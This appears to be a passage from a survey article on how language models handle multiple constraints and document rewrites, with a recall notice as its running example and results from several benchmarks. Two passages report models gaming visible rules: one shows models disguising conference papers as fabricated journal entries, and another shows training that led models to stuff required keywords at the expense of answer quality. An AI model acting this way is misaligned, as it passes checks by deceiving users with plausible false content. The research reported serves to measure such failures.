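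Differences between the models account for part of the gap in CSE. Raising each of the 15 models' own rates to the eighth power and averaging the results gives about 1.5%. Most of the rest probably comes from differences between constraints, since some sets of eight are much easier than others. Failures also coincide when constraints depend on the same feature. For example, a response with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule about sentence count. This overlap was generally weak, with an average correlation of 0.067 between pairs of constraints. No particular pairing therefore explains the fall in joint success, and a user cannot avoid it by choosing constraints that go well together.

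### Differences between models and between constraints

With eight constraints, per-constraint rates ranged from 12.1% to 80.2%. The table gives five of the 15 models.

| Model | 1 constraint | 4 constraints | 8 constraints | 12 constraints | Joint success drops below 50% at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98.4% | 90.5% | 80.2% | 53.0% | 7 constraints |
| Claude 4.7 Opus | 78.9% | 83.5% | 66.3% | 37.2% | 6 constraints |
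| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 59.6% | 30.2% | 17.9% | 4 constraints |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 80.8% | 28.0% | 12.1% | 11.6% | 3 constraints |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.4% | 52.3% | 43.0% | 37.3% | 2 constraints |

Success with one constraint is a poor guide to success with several. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better than Claude 4.7 Opus on single constraints but less than half as well on sets of eight. For 12 of the 15 models, the rate of meeting all constraints together fell below half with three constraints or fewer. Newer models can be much better. In sets of eight, GPT-5.2 met 23.3% of constraints and GPT-5.5 met 80.2%. CSE does not include the newest models of late 2026.

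Some of the decline is due to token limits, because models that reason at length can reach the limit before finishing the answer. Claude 4.7 Opus rose from tenth place to second when Vasileva raised its limit from 4,096 tokens to 16,384.

Each added constraint reduced the success rate for structural constraints, such as an exact number of words or sentences, about twice as much as for vocabulary constraints, relative to each type's original rate. Models produced an exact number of sentences every time when that was the only demand, but only 54% of the time on average across all set sizes. For including given words, the figures were 98% and 80%. Vasileva attributes the difference to the need to keep track of a count throughout the response. Many failures were near misses, such as 48 words where the prompt asked for 50.

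For the recall notice, this suggests that a model is more likely to keep the lot numbers than to meet the word limit, although "under 90 words" is easier to meet than an exact count. The comparison is an inference, because the models in CSE wrote new text and had no source to copy from. CSE also leaves out every constraint on meaning, so its results can't be used to predict how often a model would drop "only if opened".

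Telling a model to plan first did not help. Vasileva tested three models with and without a written plan before the text, giving them the same output allowance in both cases. The fitted rate was 90.2% × 0.952^(k−1) with the plan and 93.0% × 0.948^(k−1) without it. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the three, fell to 50% one constraint sooner when it planned.

### Tests closer to rewriting

*ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, November 2026) tested 14 models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, and found a similar fall in joint success. The researchers gave each model a conversation in which the user had set constraints at different points, and scored the final reply. Where programs checked the constraints, models fully succeeded on 33.4% of tasks with one constraint, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. All the tasks were possible, since GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved each one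 at least once in eight attempts while the researchers were building the test.

The per-constraint rate stayed between 33% and 40%, whereas in CSE it declined steadily. So joint success fell because each extra constraint was another one the model could fail.

Other tasks in ComplexIF used constraints on meaning, such as staying within a scope or writing for a certain audience, which are closer to what a rewrite has to satisfy. Models met 90.6% of these constraints, but only 53.0% to 76.5% of replies, depending on the model, met them all. On tasks with 15 to 20 requirements, that share averaged 28.3%. Judge models scored the replies, and changing the judge moved a model's score by 7.1 points on average. If the recall notice's 12 requirements held or failed independently, a model would have to meet each one 99.1% of the time to have a 90% chance of meeting them all (0.9^(1/12) ≈ 0.991).

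In ComplexIF, turning on Qwen3.5 27B's built-in reasoning raised its joint success on the program-checked tasks from 22.3% to 37.6%. This is compatible with the finding in CSE that planning failed, because a model that reasons before answering can also try out wording and correct it, whereas a plan only sets out what to do.

Models can follow much longer lists of demands when the demands are simpler. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini a meaningless text and a set of rules, each for replacing one word with another. The model could handle about 37 rules while making 95% of the replacements correctly. Vasileva puts the limit of reliable instruction following at five or six constraints, but clearly no single number applies to every kind of demand.

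IFScale, another test that Kutomanov describes, may be the closest parallel to a list of required items. Models wrote a business report that had to contain up to 500 given words. At 500, the best model included 68% of them. With long lists, most errors were omissions.

### When the demands conflict

A model can also fail because it cannot meet one demand without breaking another. Niimi (2026), in *Distortion Instead of Hallucination*, asked GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash for ten famous journal articles on each of 25 topics in computer science. Much of the best-known work in that field appears at conferences rather than in journals. The prompt required a volume and page numbers for every article and allowed no explanation, so a model that could not list ten suitable articles could not explain the shortfall without breaking an instruction.

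Without reasoning, the models mostly broke the rule openly, by listing conference papers and preprints as such. Reasoning made this much rarer but made distortion more common, where a model changes the details of a real paper so that it looks like a journal article. For example, GPT-5.2 might have had a choice between naming a conference and inventing a journal, volume and page range.

| Share of records | GPT-5.2, no reasoning | GPT-5.2, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, minimal reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, high reasoning |
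|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open violation of the journal rule | 74.8% | 13.2% | 66.0% | 26.0% |
| Distorted to fit the rule | 4.8% | 10.8% | 6.8% | 12.8% |

One distorted record listed Autoformer, a NeurIPS conference paper, as an IEEE journal article. Most of the improvement in compliance was genuine, since open violations fell by at least 40 percentage points in each model while distortions rose by only six. But the distortions are harder to catch. Anyone who sees "NeurIPS" in an entry can tell that it is not a journal article, but the false entry has a real title and real authors and appears to follow the rule. A model rewriting a text is given the facts, so it has less need to invent them, but it can still change one to satisfy another demand.

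Training can make models favour the stated rule over the task. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, rewarded models for meeting constraints that programs can check. In one of their examples, a response to a maths problem about flower prices repeats the required keywords over and over. In one model, the training raised the score on a standard test of such constraints from 81.1 to 92.2, but lowered the score on a test of general answer quality from 33.5 to 21.3. When they added a reward for overall quality, the model scored 86.1 on the constraint test and 31.6 on the quality test.

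A word limit causes a conflict when the required content does not fit. The 90-word limit leaves plenty of room, because a bare version of the recall notice can keep all eight items in 35 words:

> Recall: Larkmere Oat Drink, lots 4471 and 4482, sold 3 March–21 April 2026. May cause stomach illness, but only if opened. Do not taste. Refunds from retailers until 30 June 2026. Call 0808 157 0142.

If the company set a limit of 20 words, the model would have to exceed it, drop something, or say that it could not meet the limit and keep everything. Dropping "but only if opened" saves four words and leaves a fluent notice, so a company that checks only the length would not notice the omission. As with the false journal entries, the model would satisfy the visible rule by sacrificing a fact.

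Length targets make models leave out content, though less than the cut in words might suggest. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), a test of AI-written research reports, a 1,200-word target cut Qwen3.8 Max's reports by nearly half, from an average of 2,252 words to 1,198. Its score for covering the expected content fell by only about an eighth, from 49.1% to 43.3%. *Preserving What Matters* (Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues, 2026) asked models to summarise groups of related documents in 100 words and found that supporting details disappeared. A judge model gave its highest overall score to the model that broke the limit most often, so an overall score may not show which demand a model failed to meet.

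### Choosing what to ask for

An item belongs on the list of what must survive if losing it would change what a reader believes or does. Fahimi and colleagues have a language model list the facts in a source and label each as a main point or a supporting detail before it sees any summary, so a fluent draft cannot influence the list or the labels. A user can do the same by writing the list before requesting the rewrite. Each item should include what the fact refers to and any conditions on it. "Refund deadline: 30 June 2026" is better than the date alone, and "may cause illness, but only if opened" is better than separate entries for the illness and the opening.

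Shortening the list by leaving out an item does not make the task easier, because the rewrite still has to preserve that item. In the *DevIntent* experiments on program code, models broke requirements far more often when the request did not mention them. Dropping demands that do not matter, such as an exact number of sentences, does help. In a long conversation, the whole list is also worth repeating in the final message. ComplexIF found no loss over four to ten turns, but Kutomanov cites a test with up to 20 turns in which repeating the requirements at the end raised compliance by 22.3 percentage points.

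Whether to split the job depends on why joint success falls. If a longer list makes each item harder, as in CSE, shorter lists should help, since the fitted curve gives a success rate per constraint of 56% with four constraints and 41% with eight. If the rate per item stays level, as in ComplexIF, splitting the items between requests will make each part easier to check but won't make the finished notice more likely to be correct. Splitting off the length limit is a reasonable compromise. The company can ask for a plain-language version that keeps all eight items, count the words with a program, and request cuts only if there are 90 or more. It then has to check the list again, because the model may change something else when it makes the cuts.

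The request should also state which demand to relax if the model cannot meet them all. *ConInstruct* (2025), a test of conflicting instructions, distinguishes three responses: answering without mentioning the conflict, asking the user about it, and pointing it out and resolving it without asking. The company can settle this in advance by writing, for example, "If the eight items do not fit, keep them all, go over the limit and tell us." Niimi similarly advises giving models an acceptable alternative, such as permission to answer "I don't know". If the limit is fixed, as in a text message, the company should rank the items, because otherwise the choice of which one to omit is left to the model.

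## Choosing between a full rewrite and a local edit

A model can write out the whole document again with the changes included (regeneration), or it can specify changes to particular passages for a program to apply. A local edit is usually a search-and-replace instruction, a patch that lists the lines to remove and add, or a short piece of code that makes the change.

A full rewrite can introduce unwanted changes in any sentence, even if the user only asked for a new date, and the risk grows with the length of the text. A local edit leaves everything outside the edited passage unchanged, but it can miss other passages that need to change.

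The better method for the recall notice depends on the request. Putting the notice into plain language changes nearly every sentence, so it requires a full rewrite. If the company later moves the refund deadline to 31 July, a local edit to one date is enough. But if the same deadline appears on a poster and in a script for the customer care team, a model that edits only the notice will leave the old date in the other two texts.

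### Measuring damage with round trips

In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026), Laban, Schnabel and Neville of Microsoft Research tested what happens when a model edits the same document many times. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 professional domains, including accounting, recipes, crystallography and music notation. It has 310 sets of real documents, each document 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long, with five to ten editing tasks per set.

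Researchers normally need a correct version to judge an edit against. Laban and colleagues avoided this need by choosing edits that a second instruction can reverse. In one task, the model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then merges the files back into one in date order. A model that makes no mistakes will end up with the original accounts. The researchers call each pair of edits a round trip, and ran ten in a row, for a total of 20 interactions. Each edit took place in a new session, so the model saw the current documents but not the earlier conversation. It also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of distractors, documents on a related topic that the task does not require.

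After each round trip, a program written for the document's domain split the document into parts and compared them with the original. For a recipe, the ingredients and the steps each counted for 40% of the score and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score sharply, while changing it to 0.2 kg has no effect. The score depends on which parts are wrong and how much each part counts, so a score of 75% does not mean that a quarter of the words are missing. General-purpose similarity measures were a poor substitute for these domain-specific programs.

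Scores fell for all 19 models. The table gives six of them.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% |

The three best models lost about 25% on average, and the average loss across all 19 was about 50%. A short trial would not have predicted how the models ranked, since GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were almost level after one round trip but nearly 16 points apart after ten.

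Losses depended heavily on the type of document. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models finished with essentially no loss, but even Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 98% in only 11 of the 52 domains. In a separate analysis of single round trips by GPT-5.2, documents with a lot of ordinary prose lost more than repetitive, highly structured ones. The effect was modest, but it suggests that rewriting reports or letters is riskier.

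Longer documents also degraded more. Laban and colleagues took documents from five domains and cut each to several lengths. After one round trip, GPT-5.4 scored 97.3% on documents of 1,000 tokens and 90.1% on documents of 10,000. After ten round trips, the scores were 91.4% and 59.9%, so the gap grew from about 7 points to more than 31. The effect of distractors also grew with more round trips. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after one round trip and by 6.3 points after ten.

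### How errors accumulate

GPT-5.4 kept 94.3% after its first round trip. If it had lost the same proportion of what remained every time, its score after k round trips would be:

score(k) = 0.943^k

After ten round trips this gives 0.943¹⁰, or about 56%, but the measured score was 71.5%. The table compares the two at several points. Its last row comes from a longer run of the same experiment.

| Round trips | Constant loss rate | Measured |
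|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.3% | 94.3% |
| 3 | 83.9% | 85.4% |
| 5 | 74.6% | 79.4% |
| 10 | 55.6% | 71.5% |
| 50 | 5.3% | 58.7% |

The losses slow down but do not stop. They slow partly because 94.3% is an average over documents that differ greatly. Suppose half of them lose nothing and the other half lose 11.4% on each round trip. The average after one round trip is still 94.3%, but after ten it is 65%, because half the documents never get worse (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.886¹⁰). The same effect explains why models met all eight constraints in a prompt more often than you would expect from their average rate per constraint.

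Another reason is that most documents have fewer than ten editing tasks, so the later round trips repeat earlier ones, and a model does less new damage when it repeats an edit. In a smaller experiment by Laban and colleagues, GPT-5.4's score after ten round trips was 87.1% when they repeated a single task and 66.9% when they mixed the tasks. Repetition can't be the whole explanation, however, because the measured score was already almost five points above the constant-rate prediction after five round trips, when few tasks had been repeated.

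This means that making a series of different edits is riskier than repeating the same one, and that one good result is weak evidence that a different kind of edit will go well. The damage accumulates because each edit starts from the output of the last, so a user who wants several versions of a text, such as a short one and a formal one, is better off having the model make each one from the original.

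### Rare large failures

The average scores fall smoothly, but individual documents tend to decline in large drops. Laban and colleagues call a drop of at least 10 points in one round trip a critical failure, and these failures accounted for at least 80% of the total loss in every model. Between failures, a document often came through a round trip almost unchanged.

GPT-5.4 had a critical failure in the first round trip in 13.9% of runs, and at least one by the tenth in 55.2%. If every run had faced a 13.9% risk in each round trip, 78% would have had one by then (1 − 0.861¹⁰). So the risk is concentrated in certain combinations of document and task. Since 45% of runs had no critical failure in ten round trips, someone who tries a model on two or three documents could easily see only good results.

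The kind of damage also changes as models improve. To separate missing content from wrong content, the researchers counted the parts of each document, such as ingredients or ledger entries, before and after a round trip. If n_ref is the number in the original, n_gen the number afterwards and s the score, then:

coverage = min(n_gen / n_ref, 1)

deletion = 1 − coverage

corruption = coverage − s

Deletion and corruption add up to the total loss, 1 − s, where s is the score. If a recipe goes from ten ingredients to nine and scores 0.7, deletion accounts for 0.1 of the loss and corruption for 0.2. Deletion accounted for 70% to 73% of the loss in GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, the two weakest models, but only 22% to 27% in Claude 4.6 Opus and Claude 4.6 Sonnet.

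Corruption in this sense covers alterations and additions. The method may also undercount deletions, because a model that drops one ingredient and invents another leaves the total the same. In a separate analysis, the researchers labelled individual failures by type and found a smaller difference between models, with deletions making up 28% to 43% of failures. By either measure, most of the damage done by the strongest models leaves the document at roughly the right length, so checking the word count will not reveal it.

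### Why basic tools did not help

In the main experiment, the models had no tools and regenerated every file. Laban and colleagues also tested four GPT models with a harness, which is software that lets a model call tools and carries out the calls. All four did worse with the harness, by about 6 points on average, even though a model that can run code can change one line and leave the rest alone. GPT-5.4 fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, and GPT-4.1 fell from 49.5% to 40.4%.

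The result is more surprising because the harness made distractors easier to avoid. A model with tools saw only the file names and could choose which files to open, and GPT-5.4 opened just 16% of the distractors. Without tools or distractors, it scored 77.8%, 9.5 points higher than with tools.

The harness had no search-and-replace command, though. It let a model read, write and delete files, run Python code and declare the task finished. GPT-4.1 relied on writing out files in 75% of its edits and on code in 10%, while for GPT-5.4 the figures were 49% and 45%. In *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, a discussion on the programming forum Hacker News, Simon Willison objected that reading a file and writing it back is still regeneration, with an extra step. Another Hacker News commenter, who develops coding agents, doubted that search-and-replace is any more accurate than a full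 rewrite with current models.

The tasks also favour regeneration. Splitting accounts into several files touches every entry, so a local edit would protect little text. Laban and colleagues deliberately left out tasks that a short program could complete, such as sorting a spreadsheet. The experiment shows that access to tools does not prevent damage, but it did not test whether a local edit is safer when only a small part of a document needs to change.

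Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026, calls the benchmark a stress test and says the harness does not represent commercial products, which may check their own output or use tools built for one type of document. The models date from spring 2026 or earlier, and progress had been fast. GPT-4o, which scored 14.7%, and GPT-5.4 are 16 months apart.

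Round trips are also an imperfect substitute for real work. They show that damage occurred, but not whether the first edit or the reversal caused it. A partly completed edit may be easier to undo, and a judge model classed 16.7% of the edits as partial, so the scores may be too generous. Most importantly for rewriting, DELEGATE-52 required edits to be reversible. This rules out shortening a text or changing its style unless the model keeps a record of what it removed, so putting the recall notice into plain language could not be one of its tasks.

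### Comparing the methods on the same edit

*Don't Let the Model Write the YAML* (Davineni, 2026) compares methods directly, on much smaller edits. The files contain settings for software that runs on groups of servers, and each of the 83 tasks changes a single value, such as the number of copies of a program. Two models made each change five times, for 415 attempts per method. In the last row of the table, a program instead received the name of the setting and its new value, found the exact characters to change and replaced only those.

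| Method | Gemini 3.7 Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Full rewrite | 2.4% correct | 97.6% correct |
| Patch, strictly applied | 3.6% | 1.2% |
| Patch, with up to two more tries | 9.2% | 10.8% |
| Program replaces one value | 100% | 100% |

Full rewriting did not work with the smaller model but was nearly always correct with the larger one. Claude Sonnet 5's ten failures fell on six tasks, each of which it completed correctly in other attempts. A user who tested a request once could therefore have seen a correct file and then received a faulty one from the same request. A full rewrite can also exceed the output limit. In an early version of the experiment, output was limited to 4,000 tokens, so the model could not finish the file, which was about 9,300 tokens long, and only 2.4% of its rewrites were correct.

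The patches failed mainly because the models gave the wrong line numbers, which fits their difficulty with exact word and sentence counts. When Davineni used a program that ignored the line numbers and matched content instead, 67.5% of Claude Sonnet 5's patches produced the right file and the program rejected the rest. GNU patch, a more tolerant standard tool, applied 96.4% of them, but 14.0% of the applied patches were silent violations that produced a wrong file without any error message.

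The 100% in the last row is limited evidence. The program received the correct setting and value, so the experiment did not test whether a model would have named them correctly, and about 80 of the 83 tasks concern the same file. The comparison does show that a program can make a known change without risking the rest of the file, however weak the model is.

Search-and-replace avoids line numbers but needs search text that occurs only once. Liu tested the format with 97 code edits known to be correct, and 11 still produced the wrong document because the search text matched in more than one place. The same problem can occur in the recall notice, where the last sale date and the refund deadline both end in "2026". An instruction to replace "2026" with "2027" could change either or both, but searching for "30 June 2026" removes the ambiguity. Davineni's program makes no edit when it can't identify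 a single target, and programs that edit prose should do the same.

The patch format can also affect the accuracy of the edit. *To Diff or Not to Diff* (2026) reports that models edited code less accurately when the format required them to include unchanged lines around each change. The paper's proposed explanation is that the extra lines confuse the model about what to change.

Evidence for prose is thinner. *Reviser* (2026) compares two kinds of small model trained on the same data, one that issues editing actions and one that rewrites the whole text. On requests to remove bias from a text, the larger editing model scored 68.7 on SARI, which compares the words a system keeps, adds and deletes with those in human edits. The larger rewriting model scored 57.2 because it changed words that it should have kept. Returning the text untouched scored 69.1, higher than either model. The rewriting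 models were better at correcting grammar, with accuracy scores of 0.36 to 0.40, against 0.27 to 0.32 for the editing models. These models are far smaller than the ones people normally use for editing, but the grammar scores suggest that local edits are not always better.

### When the model changes more than it needs to

A model can over-edit with either method. Researchers can measure this precisely in code by breaking a working program in a known way and comparing the model's repair with the smallest possible one. Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) did this in *When Models Edit Too Much*, introducing one or two small faults into each of 400 short Python functions. Changing one or two tokens was enough to fix 91.8% of the functions.

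They measured over-editing as follows, where C is the broken code, G the known repair and M the model's repair:

excess = d(M, C) − d(G, C)

Here d(X, Y) is the smallest number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn X into Y, divided by the length of the longer version. An excess of 0 means the model changed no more than the known repair did. In one example, changing one line would have fixed the function, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and added 60, mostly for checks that nobody had requested. Its version passed the same tests as the one-line repair.

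Passing the tests and making small edits were separate abilities. GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort fixed 82.3% of the functions, but its excess was more than four times that of Claude Opus 4.7. Larger models did not consistently edit less, and reasoning reduced over-editing in some models and increased it in others. The faults that led to the most rewriting were often easy to fix. Repairs to wrong list boundaries had the largest excess, yet models fixed these faults 87.4% of the time, more often than any other heavily over-edited fault. Zhu and colleagues suggest that such a fault looks like a symptom of deeper problems, so the model treats the surrounding code as unreliable.

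The ordinary request ended by asking the model to fix and complete the function. Adding "but keep as much of the original code as possible" cut average excess by a third, from 0.195 to 0.131, and raised the share of functions fixed by 2.3 percentage points. The excess fell in all 50 combinations of model and settings, and generally fell most where it had been highest. For GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, it fell from 0.299 to 0.159.

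Most of the unwanted change remained, as it did with van Nuenen's instruction to preserve a storyteller's voice. Code also has an advantage over prose, because tests can confirm that a small repair works. A person asking for a grammar correction has no such test and may not notice that the model also changed a claim.

*WordInferBench* (Ding, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI systems on 280 tasks, with three versions of the instruction. Each task was to correct the formatting of one object in a Word document, such as a heading or a table. The requested change and the rest of the document were scored separately. An output passed the preservation check only if a program found no difference in any other object it examined.

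| System | Requested change correct | Everything else preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Opus 4.6) | 60.2% | 90.6% |
| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 41.5% | 62.7% |
| Claude Code (GLM 5.2) | 36.0% | 90.2% |
| Codex (GPT-5.4) | 32.3% | 55.7% |

The second and third rows show why both scores are necessary. Codex with GPT-5.5 made the requested change more often than Claude Code with GLM 5.2, but it also disturbed the rest of the document about four times as often. A system that did nothing would have a perfect preservation score. Although the tasks involved only formatting, some of the unwanted changes were to the text. A Word document consists of several linked files, and Ding and colleagues found that some systems edited these directly and broke the links between them. So a local edit protects a document only if the tool that applies it handles the file format correctly.

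### When one change affects several passages

The opposite error is to change too little. *The Last Mile Is the File* (Wu and Wu, 2026) tested three AI products, including Codex with gpt-6-sol, on 170 edits to spreadsheets, presentations and documents. The checks covered the changes each request required, including knock-on changes elsewhere, and the content that had to stay the same.

In one task, the user changed a rule so that flights delayed by 15 minutes or more counted as late. The edited document stated the new rule correctly, but its summary and timeline still listed a flight that was 15 minutes late as on time. Each passage reads well by itself, so a reader will find the contradiction only by comparing them. A full rewrite gives the model a chance to update every passage, but does not guarantee that it will.

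In another task, the request concerned only a payment deadline. The new text correctly said 30 days after acceptance, but it left out the existing condition that the invoice had to comply with the rules. The loss of "only if opened" from the recall notice was the same kind of error. A local edit gives limited protection against such errors because the model still rewrites the passage inside the edit and can drop a condition from it.

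The hardest 50 tasks each involved a spreadsheet, a presentation and a document, and no product passed every check on any of them. Between 92% and 100% of the results were complete sets of files that opened normally, so a user would have seen no immediate sign of trouble. But the zero pass rate overstates how bad the results were. The products earned an average of between 44 and 51 points out of 100 for the parts they got right, and the checks may have rejected some acceptable wording because no person reviewed the results. *DocOps* (2026) reports the same general pattern, with performance falling as edits depended more on earlier steps and on preserving the file's structure.

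A possible remedy is to find the affected passages before editing any of them. *LEDGER* (2026) represents the dependencies between parts of a long document as a graph and uses it to retrieve the passages relevant to an edit. A user can more simply ask the model to list every passage that mentions or relies on the fact being changed, then add any the model missed before requesting the edits.

### Matching the method to the request

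The safest way to correct a name, number or date is to have the model state the exact old text and the new text, and let a program make the replacement. The program should stop if the old text is missing or appears in more places than expected. Most word processors can do this with find-and-replace, and the user sees each match before it changes.

Grammar correction is a less obvious case. Small errors are scattered through the whole text, so a user may ask for a clean copy, which gives the model a chance to rewrite everything. A list of corrections, each beside the original sentence, makes unrequested changes easier to see and lets the user reject them one at a time. The results in *Reviser* suggest that listing corrections may reduce accuracy somewhat, though a large model may not have the same weakness.

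A plain-language rewrite requires the model to regenerate the text, but some details can be withheld from it. Before sending the recall notice to the model, the company could replace the lot numbers, dates and phone number with labels such as [LOT 1] and [PHONE], then have a program restore the originals afterward. The model could not change a digit, but it could still drop a label, which a program could detect, or put one in the wrong sentence. This method would not protect "may" or "only if opened", because the model must be able to reword the sentences that contain them.

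The DELEGATE-52 results favour giving the model short texts without unrelated material, which suggests rewriting a long report one section at a time. But a model that sees only one section can't keep it consistent with the others. If the sections share definitions, figures or conditions, the user should include those in every request and mark them as reference material that the model must not rewrite.

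## Checking a rewrite against its source

A complete check compares the two texts in both directions. The checker finds additions by looking in the source for support for each claim in the rewrite, and finds omissions by looking in the rewrite for each required item from the source.

Each comparison can miss errors that the other finds. A recall notice consisting only of "We are recalling Larkmere Oat Drink" would pass a check for additions, because the source supports its single claim, even though it omits seven of the eight required items. The original notice with an invented paragraph at the end would pass a check for omissions. Either comparison can reveal an alteration, as in the faulty notice.

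| Direction | Question for each item | Faults in the recall notice |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite to source | Does the source support this claim? | "Will cause stomach illness" is too strong, and "consult your doctor" has no basis |
| Source to rewrite | Does the rewrite still express this? | "Only if opened" is missing, and "may" has become "will" |

Searching for additions might also expose the missing condition, because a warning about every carton is broader than one about opened cartons. But if the model had dropped the phone number instead, a checker who looked only for unsupported claims would pass the notice, because every remaining claim would still be correct.

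### What quick comparisons miss

A text diff marks every insertion and deletion between two versions. It works well after a local edit, where it should mark only the requested change. After a plain-language rewrite, it marks nearly every sentence, so a dropped condition such as "only if opened" is hard to spot among dozens of harmless changes. An embedding similarity score can stay high despite the same loss. An overall grade from a judge model combines all errors into one number, which doesn't show what they were.

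Laban and colleagues tested such measures against the programs built to score documents in DELEGATE-52. They compared each measure's ranking of 9,851 documents from their main experiment with the programs' ranking, using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match and 0 when they are unrelated. GPT-5.4, as a judge rating equivalence from 0 to 100, had the highest correlation, at 0.634.

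Some of that success came from easy cases, in which a document had become much shorter or longer. Among the roughly 4,600 documents that stayed within 20% of their original length, the judge's correlation fell to 0.474. Three other measures (edit distance, shared word sequences and one of the embedding models) had correlations of around 0.40 on these documents. Squaring the judge's correlation shows that it captured about 22% of the variance in the researchers' scores, compared with about 40% on the full sample. This is the basis for the researchers' statement that generic measures captured at most 25% of the variance.

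Edit distance and word overlap penalized harmless changes of wording, while embeddings and judge models gave high scores to documents that resembled the original but contained serious errors. The second mistake is more dangerous for someone approving a rewrite. The purpose-built programs can also miss details they were not written to extract, so the 25% figure describes agreement with those programs, not with human readers.

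A judge model has even less information when it grades a text without another to compare it with. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B the same 40 questions with and without a trivial restriction, such as a ban on commas. When GPT-4o-mini graded each answer alone, the restricted answers scored 3.5% lower for quality. When it saw both answers side by side, it rated the restricted ones 23.4% lower for comprehensiveness. For a ban on bullet points, the drop was zero when answers were graded alone and 12.9% when they were compared.

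Part of that gap may come from the comparison itself, since a judge may mark an answer down for being shorter than the other one. The two tests also graded somewhat different qualities. But a separate count of facts points to a real loss. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in unrestricted answers from three small models and found only 49.8% of them in the restricted versions. The models were answering questions, not rewriting a source, but omissions from a fluent rewrite are also hard for a judge to notice without the fuller text.

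### Why omissions are harder to find

Giving a model both texts does not solve the problem, as *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) first showed with poems, number sequences and code changes from GitHub. In each of its 4,302 tasks, a model received an original document and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and had to list exactly what was missing. The two versions together average only about 5,000 tokens.

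The researchers scored the answers with F1, which combines precision P (the share of listed lines that really were missing) and recall R (the share of missing lines that the model listed):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

A model that copied the entire original would have perfect recall but poor precision, and so a low F1. The table gives four of the results.

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Code changes |
|---|---|---|---|
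| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3% | 95.4% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7% | 96.0% | 40.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 54.3% | 57.5% | 36.2% |
| GPT-4o | 38.4% | 48.1% | 39.4% |

Fu and colleagues then tested whether three models could find added lines instead of missing ones. They inserted lines from a Harry Potter dataset into the poems and code changes, at the same rate as they had removed lines. All three models scored nearly 99.5% on poems and at least 86.2% on code. Their scores for finding omissions were 56.9% lower on average. The comparison somewhat favours insertions, because a line about Hogwarts stands out in a poem or in code. An invented sentence that suits its surroundings would be harder to notice.

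The proposed explanation is based on attention, the mechanism that lets a language model draw on earlier parts of its input. For each token, the model computes a "query" and compares it with "keys" computed from the other tokens. The tokens whose keys match best have the most influence. An inserted line has keys that the model can match, whereas a deleted line leaves none in the shortened text. To detect the deletion, the model has to take a line from the original, search for its counterpart and identify it as missing.

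The researchers tested this idea by putting a marker wherever a line was missing, which raised scores by 35.7% on average. The result fits the explanation but does not prove it, because the markers also reveal where to look, which would make the task easier whatever the cause of the difficulty. Markers also can't be used to check a real rewrite, because placing them requires already knowing what is missing.

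Models did worse when fewer lines were missing, which suggests that a single lost condition would be especially hard for them to find. Fu and colleagues suggest that consecutive missing lines are easier to list than isolated ones because the model can recite them without interruption. Reasoning improved scores by only 7.9% and used an average of 8,000 extra tokens, more than the length of the input. The models may have been reconstructing the document to find the gaps.

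An ordinary diff program would get every AbsenceBench task right, because the surviving lines are identical in both versions. A paraphrase changes the wording, so the checker has to decide whether different words express the same fact, as well as whether anything is missing.

The models tested in AbsenceBench date from early 2025 or before, so their scores are a poor guide to how current models perform. Later evidence suggests that the difficulty has shrunk but not disappeared. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) planted errors in answer keys, which are lists of acceptable answers, and tested models as reviewers of those keys. Small models caught wrongly included answers six to seven times as often as missing ones. For a frontier model, the ratio was only about 1.4 to 1.5.

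That improvement was misleading, because the frontier model also proposed additions to keys from which nothing was missing. To correct for this, the researchers subtracted the rate of needless additions from the detection rate:

corrected detection = detection rate − false alarm rate

After the correction, the model still detected wrongly included answers. Its score for omissions was indistinguishable from zero on keys with a complete, known set of answers. On keys built from WordNet, a database of English vocabulary, the score was below zero because the model added wrong answers faster than it recovered right ones. Reviewing an answer key is harder than checking a rewrite in one respect, since the reviewer has to think of the missing answer instead of looking it up in a source. But the correction matters for any check, because without it a judge that complains about every text would get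 credit for finding every omission.

### Omissions in clinical notes

Medicine offers the closest evidence on omissions in realistic documents, because hospitals and clinics already use AI to draft notes and summaries. Several audits found that omissions were the most common error. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) cites three in which omissions made up between 54% and 86.3% of all errors in drafted notes. *OmitEHR* (Lin, Welch and colleagues, 2026) cites another in which clinicians read 147 AI-generated chart summaries and found 46 omissions but only five unsupported statements.

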